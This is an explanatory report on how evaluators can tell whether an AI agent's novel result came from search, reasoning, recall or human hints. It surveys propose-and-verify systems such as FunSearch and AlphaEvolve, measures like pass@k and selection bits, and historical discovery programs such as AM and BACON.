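# Telling search from cross-domain reasoning when an AI agent finds something new

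## What search and reasoning mean when an agent finds something new

AI agents are AI models that act over many steps, using tools such as code and web search. Some now produce proofs, programs and scientific findings that nobody had before. An agent may work out what the problem requires and go fairly directly to an answer, perhaps with an idea from another field. Or it may try a very large number of possible answers and keep whichever one passes a check. It may also repeat something from its training data, or follow a hint from the person running it. The finished proof or program can look the same in every case, so finding out how the agent got there requires other evidence.

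Knowing whether an agent found a result by search or by reasoning helps an evaluator predict what it will do next. Suppose two agents deliver the same new result, one after three attempts and the other after a million. The second agent relied on a fast automatic check and a large search budget (the attempts, money and computing time that went into the result, including failures), and it will probably need both again. The first agent may have a method that also works on the next problem. But it may also have seen the answer before, had a lucky run, or received most of the solution in its instructions, and in those cases its three attempts are a poor basis for predicting how it will do on other problems.

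### The propose-and-verify loop

Most discovery systems built on language models share one design. The model, called the proposer, writes a candidate solution, and a program, called the verifier, scores it. The best candidates then go back into the model's prompt for the next attempt. *LabBook* (2026) describes this evolutionary loop as the common arrangement in systems that write programs to make discoveries, although the systems differ a good deal in how they choose which earlier attempts the model sees.

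FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, is an early and simple case. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) explains that a person first writes an evaluation function, which scores any solution, and usually a program skeleton with one piece left open. If the task is to collect as many vectors as possible under some constraint, the skeleton adds vectors one at a time, and the open piece is a function that decides which to try first. This function can start out trivial.

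The loop then runs automatically. The system draws two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring high scorers, sorts them by score, and adds the header of a new version for the model to complete. It runs what the model writes, discards programs that crash or give invalid output, and stores the rest. The database keeps several separate populations, or "islands", so that one early success does not displace every other approach. Periodically, the system clears the worse half of the islands and refills them with copies of good programs from the others. The team chose a fast model over a better one and drew about a million samples from it.

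The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) that nobody tells the model which problem it is working on or what the surrounding program does. The model receives two versions of a subroutine and writes a third. Users can add some background in the code's comments, but by Davis's account the result depends mostly on the verifier and the people who wrote the skeleton.

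AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, keeps the loop but gives the proposer much more information. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe prompts that can include earlier programs with their scores, written instructions, equations and whole research papers. The proposer responds with edits to a file that can be hundreds of lines long. It combines a fast model that generates many suggestions with a stronger one that occasionally generates better ones. Thousands of samples are enough, compared with the millions FunSearch used.

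The number of those samples depends on what counts as a sample. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) call AlphaEvolve "a sophisticated search algorithm". They mostly ran it in a mode where each candidate is itself a search program with a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can. A single call to the language model can therefore start a low-compute search through millions of objects, and the same run contains thousands of programs and billions of objects.

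Newer systems make the count even less clear. According to *AgentDiscover* (2026), the model in AlphaEvolve and its relatives only makes proposals inside a loop that people designed and fixed in advance, whereas some recent systems let a coding agent run the search and decide which past attempts to read. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) presents an agent that runs its own experiments between formal evaluations, and counting only the formal evaluations would miss them.

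### Four explanations of one result

A small invented example shows how different routes can lead to the same output. An observatory wants to place four antennas at whole-kilometre marks on a straight track six kilometres long, so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. As far as the astronomers know, nobody has published a layout. Placing the antennas at 0, 1, 4 and 6 kilometres works, because the distances between pairs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 kilometres.

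An agent could find this layout by **search**, which means trying many candidates and keeping those that score well with the verifier. The track has seven marks, so there are 35 ways to choose four of them. Two of these work, this layout and its mirror image (0, 2, 5 and 6), so even an agent that understands nothing about the problem will soon find one.

It could also get there by **directed reasoning**, using what it understands about the problem to choose each step so that it tries few candidates. Four antennas make six pairs, and the track allows only six different distances, so every distance from 1 to 6 must occur exactly once. A distance of 6 requires an antenna at each end. A distance of 5 requires another antenna one kilometre from an end, say at 1. The last antenna then has four possible places, and all but position 4 repeat a distance.

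Analogical transfer, where the agent uses the structure of a solution from one field (the source) to solve a problem in another (the target), belongs under the same heading. Suppose the agent knows the solution to an old puzzle about a ruler that has only four marks but can measure every whole length from one to six. If it recognises that placing antennas on a track is the same problem as placing marks on a ruler, it can write down the answer at once.

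Under **recall**, the agent reproduces a solution, or the decisive step of one, from its training data or the prompt. For example, an engineer's report from decades ago might contain this exact layout, unknown to the astronomers. Under **human guidance**, the idea comes from a person. If the astronomer's prompt suggests using both ends of the track and the mark next to one of them, the astronomer has supplied most of the solution and the agent has only four places left to try.

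More than one of these explanations can easily apply to the same discovery. The agent that used the ruler puzzle had to recall it first, and the agent with the hint still had to search a little. A searching agent that noticed only that the ends must be occupied would cut its candidates from 35 to ten before trying any.

Real projects are mixed in the same way. Davis recounts how Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the FunSearch team, read one of the evolved programs, noticed a symmetry that nobody had recognised, and used it to narrow the next search. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the person using it was an expert on the problem, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always improved the outcome. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematics, reports that runs can fall into unproductive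 loops where the score rises slowly by chance, so somebody has to watch them while they are running.

The novelty of a result only partly settles how an agent found it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best published result on an established open problem is a clear indication that the model did not retrieve the answer from its training data. This is a good argument about the finished answer, but it leaves open whether the decisive step had already been published for a different problem. The argument is also weaker for obscure questions than for famous ones, since a result can be new to the agent and its users but already known in the wider field. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) include this possibility in their definition of discovery in *Large Discovery Models*.

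There is also no sharp line between recall and reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) separates near-exact memorisation from a looser "comprehension", in which a model completes a familiar pattern without working through the steps. In the paper's hypothetical example, one model has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain type and another has seen ten thousand. The next question of that type may require substantial reasoning from the first model and hardly any from the second, and a correct answer does not show how much reasoning a model did.

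The antenna agents differ in how well they do on a larger track. Five antennas can be placed on an eleven-kilometre track in 792 ways, and seven on a twenty-five-kilometre track in 657,800. Search still works while checking takes little compute, but the compute needed grows quickly. The engineer's report is useless unless it lists the larger layouts. The ruler analogy helps only an agent that knows longer rulers of the same sort. Even the counting argument is somewhat weaker, because five antennas make ten pairs and the eleven-kilometre track allows eleven distances, so one distance can go unused.

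### The view that all problem solving is search

So far this report has treated reasoning as something other than search, a contrast that one of the oldest positions in AI research rejects. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon define a problem as a test for solutions together with a generator of possible solutions. The solver works in a problem space, a set of situations that includes the starting point and the goal, with moves that turn one situation into another. On this view, both people and computers solve problems by producing and modifying structures until one passes the test.

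Newell and Simon's simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A poor generator produces numbers and substitutes each one for X. A better one compares the equation with the form a solution must take, X = some expression, and removes the differences one at a time. It subtracts CX from both sides, then subtracts B, then divides by A − C. Newell and Simon count this as search too, with a search tree that has one branch at every step. The tree contains no errors because every step the generator produces keeps the equation true.

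Chess lies in between. The chess programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred. The grandmasters' advantage lay in choosing which branches to consider, and much of that choice came from memory of about 50,000 patterns that bring a move to mind on sight. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence, and that a problem is hard because it *would* take a great deal of search if the solver knew less.

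Newell and Simon extended the point with a checkerboard that has lost two diagonally opposite corners, asking whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. One could try every arrangement, or notice that the missing corners have the same colour. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists. Newell and Simon suspected that even this apparent insight comes from search, but through possible ways of describing the board rather than possible coverings.

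This view is still in use. *SHELDON* (2026) treats reasoning as a search over hypotheses and observations. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and when to stop depend on the results of earlier steps.

Some sceptics conclude that if every solution comes from search, "genuine reasoning" is only a flattering name for a search that nobody watched. The physicist Andrzej Odrzywołek comes close to saying so. He had a computer enumerate candidate operations until it found one that, together with the number 1, reproduces every function on a scientific calculator. In *Diversity of EML-type operators*, written amid a run of AI-generated counterexamples to old conjectures, Odrzywołek (2026) holds that new knowledge is "always brute-force search in disguise", with the explanation usually supplied afterwards. He answers the objection that a good student uses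 an algorithm and does not guess by asking where the algorithm came from, since algorithms can be enumerated too.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In 1960 Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought consists of blind variation followed by selection. Gabora (2013) objects that each sketch an artist makes changes the standard for judging the next, so the artist is not selecting among competing sketches. This objection hardly applies to FunSearch, whose evaluation function stays fixed, but it applies more to an agent that reads its own failures and changes what it is trying to build.

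### The working distinction

Every discovery may have a search somewhere behind it, but Odrzywołek himself adds that an algorithm, once found, can be used forever. This is the important point for an evaluator, because an agent that already has the algorithm doesn't have to repeat the search that produced it. The agent can solve the next problem with little computation if the search took place long ago, in the history of mathematics or in the training of a model, but it has to search again if the search took place during this run.

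The useful questions are therefore how much the proposer narrowed the candidates before the verifier saw any, and how much selection narrowed them afterwards. In the antenna case, an uninformed search gives the verifier all 35 placements, while the counting argument leaves four. It also matters whether the success carries over to new problems. Without that test, the scheme would rank a copied answer above everything else, since an agent that recalls the solution or reads it in its prompt needs only one candidate.

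AlphaEvolve used thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions, which suggests that the proposer now avoids some of the weak candidates that selection previously had to filter out. It is unclear how much of this change is due to the model, because the prompts also changed, and people supplied many of the instructions and papers in them.

The balance between search and reasoning matters most where checking is slow or expensive. Yu and colleagues observe that an agent can test only a small fraction of the ideas it generates in laboratory science. A system that needs a million checks is useful in mathematics or programming, where a computer does the checking, but may be close to useless in a field where each check takes a technician a week.

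The difference between search and reasoning is a matter of degree. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) describes an idea by its initial probability, its eventual usefulness, and how much its creator knew about that usefulness beforehand. Together these give a scale of "sightedness" rather than a choice between blind and sighted. Language models are rarely at the blind end of this scale. Even without a description of the problem, FunSearch's model wrote plausible code, which random strings of characters almost never are.

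These questions also don't settle whether a machine "understands" what it has found. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) looks for understanding in a new conceptual idea that people can grasp once it is explained and then build on. That is a reasonable thing to want from a discovery, but it concerns what people can do with the output. Ellenberg, for example, learned something about the structure of a problem from a program written by a language model that had been shown two old subroutines but no statement of the problem.

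## Measures of how much of a result came from selection

Several measures from software testing, information theory, mathematics and the psychology of creativity quantify what the proposer and the verifier each contributed to a result. Many of them depend on the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

### Success over repeated attempts

Let p be the probability that one attempt passes the verifier, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for another, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success, known as pass@k, is therefore

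pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (p = 0.001), the chance of at least one success is about 63% in 1,000 attempts and about 95% in 3,000. An agent that fails 99.9% of the time will therefore look reliable to anyone who sees only the best of its 3,000 attempts.

Usually nobody knows p, and evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a sample. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python, on 164 hand-written problems. They drew n = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number c that passed the tests, and computed

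1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one. It is tempting to put c/n into the first formula instead, but on average that gives too low an answer. If one program in 200 passes and k is 100, exactly half of all groups of 100 contain the correct program, so the estimate is 50%. The shortcut gives 39%.

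A benchmark score averages pass@k over many problems. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes each problem as having its own S-shaped curve, and the average can hide large differences between them. Chen and colleagues print three problems on which a single Codex program passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives these results:

| Attempts | p = 0.9 | p = 0.17 | p = 0.005 | Average |
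|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 17% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 84% | 5% | 63% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 39% | 80% |

Repeated attempts make little difference on the easiest problem and a very large difference on the other two. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent reached a particular result needs p for that problem, which a benchmark average doesn't give.

Pass@k also assumes that something can recognise a correct answer. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score when an oracle that knows the tests picks the best of k samples. In their experiments, a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples, choosing the one with the highest probability per token under the model raised this to 44.5%, while choosing one that passed the tests raised it to 77.5%, so most of the improvement came from the verifier.

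The value of p also depends on how people run the model. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best with a low randomness setting when given one attempt and a much higher setting when given 100. More randomness produces more varied programs, which helps when only one of them has to work.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the estimator requires every sample to be an independent draw and n to be reasonably large compared with k. An agent that reads its own failures breaks the independence condition. A calculation from its first-attempt success rate would be too low if its chance of success rises as it learns, and too high if it keeps making the same mistake.

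### What selection adds, in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Picking one of N candidates supplies at most log2 N bits, because that is how many such questions it takes to identify one of N equally likely options. The limit is about 13.3 bits for 10,000 candidates and about 20 bits for a million.

Choosing one of 10,000 candidates supplies at most about 13.3 bits, which is very little compared with the information in a finished program or proof. A character drawn at random from the alphabet and the space carries about 4.75 bits, so 13.3 bits would determine fewer than three characters. If an agent delivers a working 50-line program after 10,000 candidates, nearly all of the content came from the proposer's training, prompt or reasoning. The verifier's few bits may still have been essential, since they separated the working program from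 thousands of plausible failures.

The antenna problem from the previous section shows how to divide the credit. Singling out one of 35 placements takes about 5.1 bits. The counting argument leaves four placements, and choosing among those takes 2 bits. The argument therefore supplied the other 3.1 bits. If the astronomer put the argument in the prompt, those bits came from the astronomer.

The limit of log2 N often overstates how much selection contributes. With a verifier that only passes or fails candidates, selection raises the chance of success from p to pass@N, so it contributes log2(pass@N / p) bits to a success. With p = 0.001 and 1,000 attempts, success becomes about 632 times as likely, which is 9.3 bits. With 10,000 attempts, the figure is still only about 10 bits, because most of the additional successes are redundant. If the proposer succeeds half the time without selection,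 selection can contribute at most one bit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses an expression of the same form, with the probability of an individual output in place of p, to bound how much selection can change a model's output.

Many verifiers give graded scores, and the usual procedure is then best-of-N: draw N candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Researchers describe its effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the upper bound

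ln N − (N − 1)/N

The bound follows from ranking the proposer's possible outputs. Let u be the share of its outputs that score lower than a given candidate. For a single draw, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The winner, the best of N draws, falls below u only if all N draws do. This has probability u^N, so the winner's density is N·u^(N − 1). Averaging the natural logarithm of this density over the winners gives the formula. For N = 10,000 this is 8.2 in natural units, or 11.8 bits. This is less than 13.3 bits because the winner does not always come from the top ten-thousandth of the proposer's range.

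The divergence measures how far selection has moved the output from what the proposer would normally write. It does not measure quality, since keeping the longest of 10,000 candidates could give the same divergence as keeping the most accurate one. If the proposer always writes the same thing, the divergence is zero however many candidates it generates.

All these figures are for a single choice at the end, but FunSearch and its successors select repeatedly and feed the best candidates back to the model. Keeping the best of 100 candidates in each of ten rounds can supply up to 6.6 bits per round, or 66 bits in total, while a single choice from the same 1,000 candidates supplies at most 10. Counting candidates can therefore badly understate the role of selection in an evolutionary loop.

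### Hint length and Levin search

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, proposes measuring how much help an expert would need to find a given proof. The idea appears in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, where nine mathematicians discuss a counterexample that an OpenAI model found in May 2026. Gowers calls this measure "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Gowers replaces the program with hints and the computer with experts.

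Gowers suggests that the difficulty of a proof is something like 2^k + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time an expert needs to finish from them. The first term is 2^k rather than k because an expert without the hints can always try every k-bit sequence in turn.

Suppose a proof takes an expert 5,000 hours with no hint, 400 hours with a 5-bit hint and 20 hours with a 10-bit hint. If trying one hint takes one hour, the totals are 5,001, 432 and 1,044 hours. The 5-bit hint gives the lowest total, so the difficulty is 432.

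Gowers notes that this leaves out the time it takes to explore the possible hints and says that one can adjust for it, but he gives no formula. An expert has to work with a bad hint for a while before giving up on it. The harshest adjustment would count the full time t for every hint, for a total of 2^k × t. The three totals then become 5,000, 12,800 and 20,480 hours, and the expert does best by ignoring hints. The difficulty of the proof therefore depends heavily on how quickly an expert can tell that a hint is bad.

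Gowers also corrects for surprise. He imagines a "hint book" that gives short codes to hints that are often useful, in which "look for a counterexample" might take only one bit. But he and most others believed the conjecture was true, and he had never thought of trying to disprove it, so he argues that this hint should count for more than one bit. One way to calculate the number comes from information theory, where a message expected with probability q carries log2(1/q) bits. If experts gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, the hint would be worth 4.3 bits.

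Gowers's impression is that the hints for this proof would be fairly short even with surprise included, partly because many of the ideas were already in the literature. An expert who knows the relevant paper needs no hint for a step taken from it, and another expert may need only "look it up". Recall therefore adds little to hint length, so short hints do not show that an agent worked the steps out for itself.

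The product 2^k × t resembles the running time of universal search, a much older method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in 1973. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, explains the method. The search runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program of length l bits 2^−l of the total time. It checks each output and stops when one passes. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time, so if it needs 1,000 steps to find the answer, the search takes about a million steps.

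*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) states the general guarantee that universal search takes at most 2^l times as long as the best solver for the task, where l is that solver's length. The logarithm of this maximum time is the solver's length plus the logarithm of its running time. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) used the same sum in an account of task difficulty, eleven years before Gowers's remarks.

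Levin's search assumes no knowledge of the subject, whereas Gowers assumes an expert, so Levin's version is easier to define but much less practical. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* points out that the method works well only when checking is fast, and that the factor 2^l, where l is the solver's length in bits, limits its use. For a solver only 100 bits long, the factor is about 10^30.

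A language model avoids most of this search because it assigns plausible programs far more probability than 2^−l. If it writes a working program once in 1,000 attempts, the program has an effective length of about 10 bits for that model, however many characters it contains.

### Sighted and blind attempts

Pass@k scores an agent that knew its answer would work the same as one that guessed. Simonton's scale of sightedness distinguishes the two. It multiplies three values between 0 and 1: initial probability (p), usefulness (u) and prior knowledge of that usefulness (v). Solving a quadratic equation with the standard formula scores 1 on all three, so its sightedness is 1. A lucky guess may also come to mind first and work perfectly, but its v is 0, so its sightedness is 0.

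Simonton averages the products for a set of ideas and defines blindness as 1 minus that average. One of his examples is James Watson's attempt to fit together the four bases of DNA, where one of four possible arrangements was right. If all four were equally likely to occur to Watson, p and v were both 0.25 for the correct arrangement, and its sightedness was 0.0625. The other three score zero because they were useless. The average is about 0.016, so the set was more than 98% blind.

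*The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) later defined blindness by prior knowledge alone, so an idea is blind to the extent that v is close to 0. Under this definition, Watson's correct arrangement would be about 75% blind. Only the definition has changed, so a blindness score means little without it.

Simonton also defines the creativity of an idea as (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), and concludes that highly creative ideas cannot be highly sighted. This follows largely from how the two scores are defined, since raising p or v increases sightedness and reduces creativity. It therefore gives little reason to think that every important AI discovery must involve a good deal of blind search. Simonton acknowledges that the theory can look like a tautology, but argues that it makes testable predictions, for example that creativity should vary most among the least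 sighted ideas.

An evaluator could apply part of this scheme to an agent. Repeated sampling gives an estimate of p, and the verifier gives u. Prior knowledge is harder to measure, because Simonton uses the term for something in one person's head. The evaluator could have the agent predict each candidate's score before the verifier runs, and compare the predictions with the results. Accurate predictions would be evidence against blind search, but an agent that had memorised the answer would also make them.

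### Changing the vocabulary

The measures above take the range of possible candidates as given. Wang and Buehler (2026), in *Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science*, ask whether the agent changed that range. In their terms, retrieval adds something the existing vocabulary can describe, such as a known protein structure. Search finds a new combination of existing kinds of objects and operations. Discovery adds a new kind of object, operation, tool or test to the vocabulary, so the system can state candidates it could not state before. Describing the squares by colour in the checkerboard puzzle is a simple example.

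Wang and Buehler's main example is a system that looks for a formula to predict which parts of a protein are most flexible. One component picks proteins likely to expose errors in the current formula, and another proposes changes. The system accepts a change only if the change reduces the total bits needed to write down the formula and its remaining errors. It accepted 25 of 388 proposals. The final formula multiplies the local softness of each part by how much that part participates in the protein's slowest collective motion. Both quantities derive from ones the system had at the start. Multiplying them was new, and Wang and Buehler count the system's acceptance of that operation as the discovery.

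They express this in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. Here the objects are kinds of data and the arrows are permitted operations. A standard construction called a left Kan extension carries everything the system already had into the enlarged vocabulary. The discovery added the accepted results outside this carried-over material.

People can use a system's records to check whether a result meets the definition, without judging how novel or impressive it feels. The definition's weakness is that the classification depends on the system's initial vocabulary. If the designers had allowed multiplication from the beginning, the same formula would have counted as search. Wang and Buehler acknowledge that engineers currently choose this vocabulary, and they list learning it from data as an open problem.

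*Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction, but adds that extending the scientific language is justified only if the old language still fits badly after refitting and the extended one fits well. The paper's example is the step to special relativity, which adds a speed that is the same for all observers and a new rule for combining velocities. This condition would exclude needless new terms, although it too depends on the language the agent starts with.

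Neither proposal shows whether an agent reached the new vocabulary by reasoning. The protein system rejected about 94% of the changes it considered, so what Wang and Buehler call its "discovery" was also the product of what this report calls a search.

### Search that the counts miss

A language model can search within its reasoning trace, the text it produces before its final answer. Suppose it tries 500 constructions there, rejects 499 and submits the last. Pass@k counts this as one attempt, so the formula log2 N gives a limit of zero bits from selection. If the model had sent the same 500 constructions to an outside verifier, the limit would have been about 9 bits. The search is the same size in both cases, although in the first the model had to recognise the good construction by itself.

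A report that a model succeeded on its first try doesn't show how many ideas it tried along the way. Alon and colleagues, for example, state only that the model generated the unit distance proof "in one shot". Gowers saw no obvious sign in the model's reasoning that it explores hints much less efficiently than people do, but he acknowledged that a lot of additional thought could lie behind each step it presents. The number of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, is a better measure of this search than the number of attempts, but it doesn't separate abandoned ideas from calculation and checking.

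Search can also take place before the run begins. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing against itself. Before each move in these training games, it ran a tree search of 800 simulations, guided by a neural network. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices. The improved network then guided the next round of searches. After millions of games, the network could suggest strong moves without any search.

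The same thing can happen with proofs or programs. If a model finds a certain kind of proof once in 1,000 attempts before training and half the time afterwards, the most selection can contribute falls from 10 bits to 1. Training put the other 9 bits into the model's weights. A low bit count in the latest run is still a fair guide to how much search similar problems will need, but a poor guide for problems unlike those in training, where p may be as low as it was before.

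Hint length has a different problem, because it depends on who receives the hint. "This is the ruler puzzle" is enough to solve the antenna problem for someone who knows the puzzle, but it doesn't help anyone else. Gowers says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail, and he had to ask a colleague, Will Sawin, what a helpful later hint would be. Sawin suggested using a sequence of number fields of increasing degree, a hint that would mean little to most people outside the subject.

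Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity has a milder version of this problem. Switching to another programming language changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long texts. But when the whole hint is only a few bits long, the difference between two experts can be larger than the quantity being measured.

An evaluator can measure the value of a hint by comparing the agent's success rate with and without it. If a one-line hint raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 25%, a 250-fold increase, the hint was worth about 8 bits to that agent. The same calculation gives a rough value for the guidance a person supplied in a real project, if the evaluator can rerun the agent without that guidance.

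## Past debates over programs said to make discoveries

Researchers were arguing about machine discovery in the 1970s, decades before language models. The disputed programs were simple enough that a determined critic could go through their rules and data. Several arguments still lasted for years, because a successful run did not show how much of the work people had done beforehand. A few tests settled particular points, and evaluators could use most of those tests on AI agents.

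### AM and Eurisko

In 1976, Douglas Lenat introduced AM, a program that did simple mathematical research. His *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reports that AM started with about a hundred very incomplete concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets. It also had about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try and what to find interesting.

AM's heuristics shared an agenda, a list of small tasks in order of priority, each with reasons attached. One task was to find a generalisation of prime numbers, because primes had turned out to be useful. AM took the top task and ran the heuristics that applied to it, which could fill in examples, define a new concept or add more tasks to the agenda. In one hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and results, including the natural numbers, arithmetic, and the fact that every whole number above 1 breaks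 down into primes in only one way.

Lenat himself said that most of AM's other concepts were either already known or worthless. One tested whether x equals y and inserted the answer, true or false, into a set z.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that the techniques of Lenat's program AM were obscure despite its impressive performance. They worked through Lenat's published account and concluded that it did not match the program. Lenat conceded most of the details. His thesis listed 242 separate rules, but the program had only about 150, some very large, because he had often coded several rules as one. He maintained that he had described the agenda correctly. He also said that some of the "obscurities" were central to how AM worked, since much of its power came from writing and testing tiny Lisp programs.

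Lenat later concluded, in *EURISKO*, that AM's edits to its programs had a high "hit rate" only because Lisp and mathematics are so closely related. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp functions and made new ones by editing the code, for example by combining two functions or dropping an argument. One such function might check whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then applying itself to the rest of each list. Without the comparison of first items, it checks only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number.

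The evidence came when Lenat applied the same kinds of edit to a different subject, the heuristics themselves, hoping to improve them. The results were almost always useless or worse. The editing operations had not changed, so the difference lay in how well Lisp suited the subject. Lenat's thesis had credited the heuristics with AM's success, but in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, he and Brown admitted that much of the credit belonged to the representation, meaning the form in which a program describes its subject.

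Eurisko, AM's successor, used a new language for heuristics that spread each rule over dozens of labelled slots, so a simple edit usually produced a rule that at least made sense. AM had this property by luck, but Lenat had to engineer it for Eurisko. Eurisko worked in eight areas, including chip design and fleet design for a game called Traveller. It kept a separate agenda for each topic and could split or merge these agendas. In one run it gave Traveller its own agenda, ran out of things to try, and merged it back into "Games" days later. Lenat also hoped that Eurisko would improve its own control code, but its attempts always produced bugs.

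Haase (1987) observes in *Discovery Systems* that AM did not fulfill its apparent promise, since no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. Haase also remarks that Lenat was unusual in returning to the question of why AM worked, because AI researchers tended to drop a project after a handful of examples.

### BACON and the choice of variables

BACON was a series of programs by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow that looked for laws in tables of numbers. It put into practice Newell and Simon's view that discovery is a form of search. Its best-known result was Kepler's third law, which states that the square of the time a planet takes to orbit the sun is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun.

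The first version received the distances (D) and periods (P) of three invented planets. BACON compared columns of numbers. If two columns rose together, it divided one by the other. If one rose while the other fell, it multiplied them. If a column stayed constant, BACON reported a law. The last three columns of this table are the ones it worked out for itself:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
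|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

1. D and P rise together, so BACON divides them and gets D/P, which falls.
2. D rises while D/P falls, so it multiplies them and gets D²/P, which rises.
3. D²/P rises while D/P falls, so it multiplies these two and gets D³/P². This is 1 for every planet, and BACON reports Kepler's law.

BACON needed only three new columns, but its makers had prepared the table. As Heeffer points out in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, they acknowledged that the numbers "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". The low count of candidates is therefore weak evidence of directed reasoning. A later version, BACON.3, used figures for the six planets from Mercury to Saturn and allowed for some error.

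In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that people had done the hard part before BACON started. Kepler had many kinds of data, open to many interpretations, and had to work out that he should compare distance and period. The BACON team already knew the answer and gave the program only those two quantities.

BACON's work on refraction, the bending of light as it passes from one material to another, is open to the same objection. By the law of refraction, the sines of the light's angles on either side of the boundary have a constant ratio for a given pair of materials. BACON.4 received the sines rather than the angles, and BACON.5 received the lengths of two triangle sides whose ratio is the sine. Two of the sines in Heeffer's reproduction of the BACON.4 table are 1.152 and 1.273, which cannot have been measured because no sine can be greater than 1.

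Heeffer also looked at the data available before the law of refraction was known. For light passing from air into water, the astronomer Ptolemy gave refraction angles of 8, 15.5 and 22.5 degrees for incoming angles of 10, 20 and 30 degrees, and so on up to 80. Each increase is half a degree smaller than the one before. If x is the incoming angle in tens of degrees, the formula (33x − x²)/4 fits all eight entries exactly. Heeffer attributes this to an ancient practice of building tables from steadily shrinking increases. A program that searched Ptolemy's table for a pattern should therefore have found this formula and missed the true law.

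Simon's side replied with an experiment on people. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 students the planets' distances and periods without saying what the numbers represented, and recorded the students as they looked for a law. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close.

This is good evidence that people can get from the table to the law by search, without knowing any astronomy. The step isn't trivial, since most of the students failed. But the experiment doesn't answer the objection, because the students received the same two well-chosen columns as the program. A proper test would start from the much larger and messier data that Kepler had. Langley and colleagues themselves guessed that finding laws in data might take 1 to 10 percent of a scientist's time, so BACON doesn't address most of the job.

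*An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* (2015) lists the ideal gas law, Ohm's law and Coulomb's law among BACON's rediscoveries, so the program's rules were evidently not specific to planets. People still had to choose what went into its tables.

### Swanson's links between separate literatures

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose blood vessels tighten in the cold and cut off circulation to the fingers and toes. He got the idea from reading papers, using what researchers now call the A–B–C method. If some papers connect A with B and others connect B with C, but none connects A with C, a link between A and C is a candidate discovery.

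About 2,000 articles covered Raynaud's syndrome and about 1,000 covered dietary fish oil, and the two groups appeared to be isolated from each other. Both discussed blood thickness, the tendency of platelets to clump, and how blood vessels react. These shared topics, called B terms, connected the disease to the oil.

The result crosses two fields, but the method is a search. It lists everything connected with A (the B terms), then everything connected with those (the C terms), and removes the pairs that somebody has already published. If A has 50 B terms and each leads to 100 C terms, someone has to judge which of up to 5,000 chains make medical sense. The method joins two statements about the same blood and vessels. It doesn't carry the structure of one solved problem over to another, so it isn't analogical transfer either.

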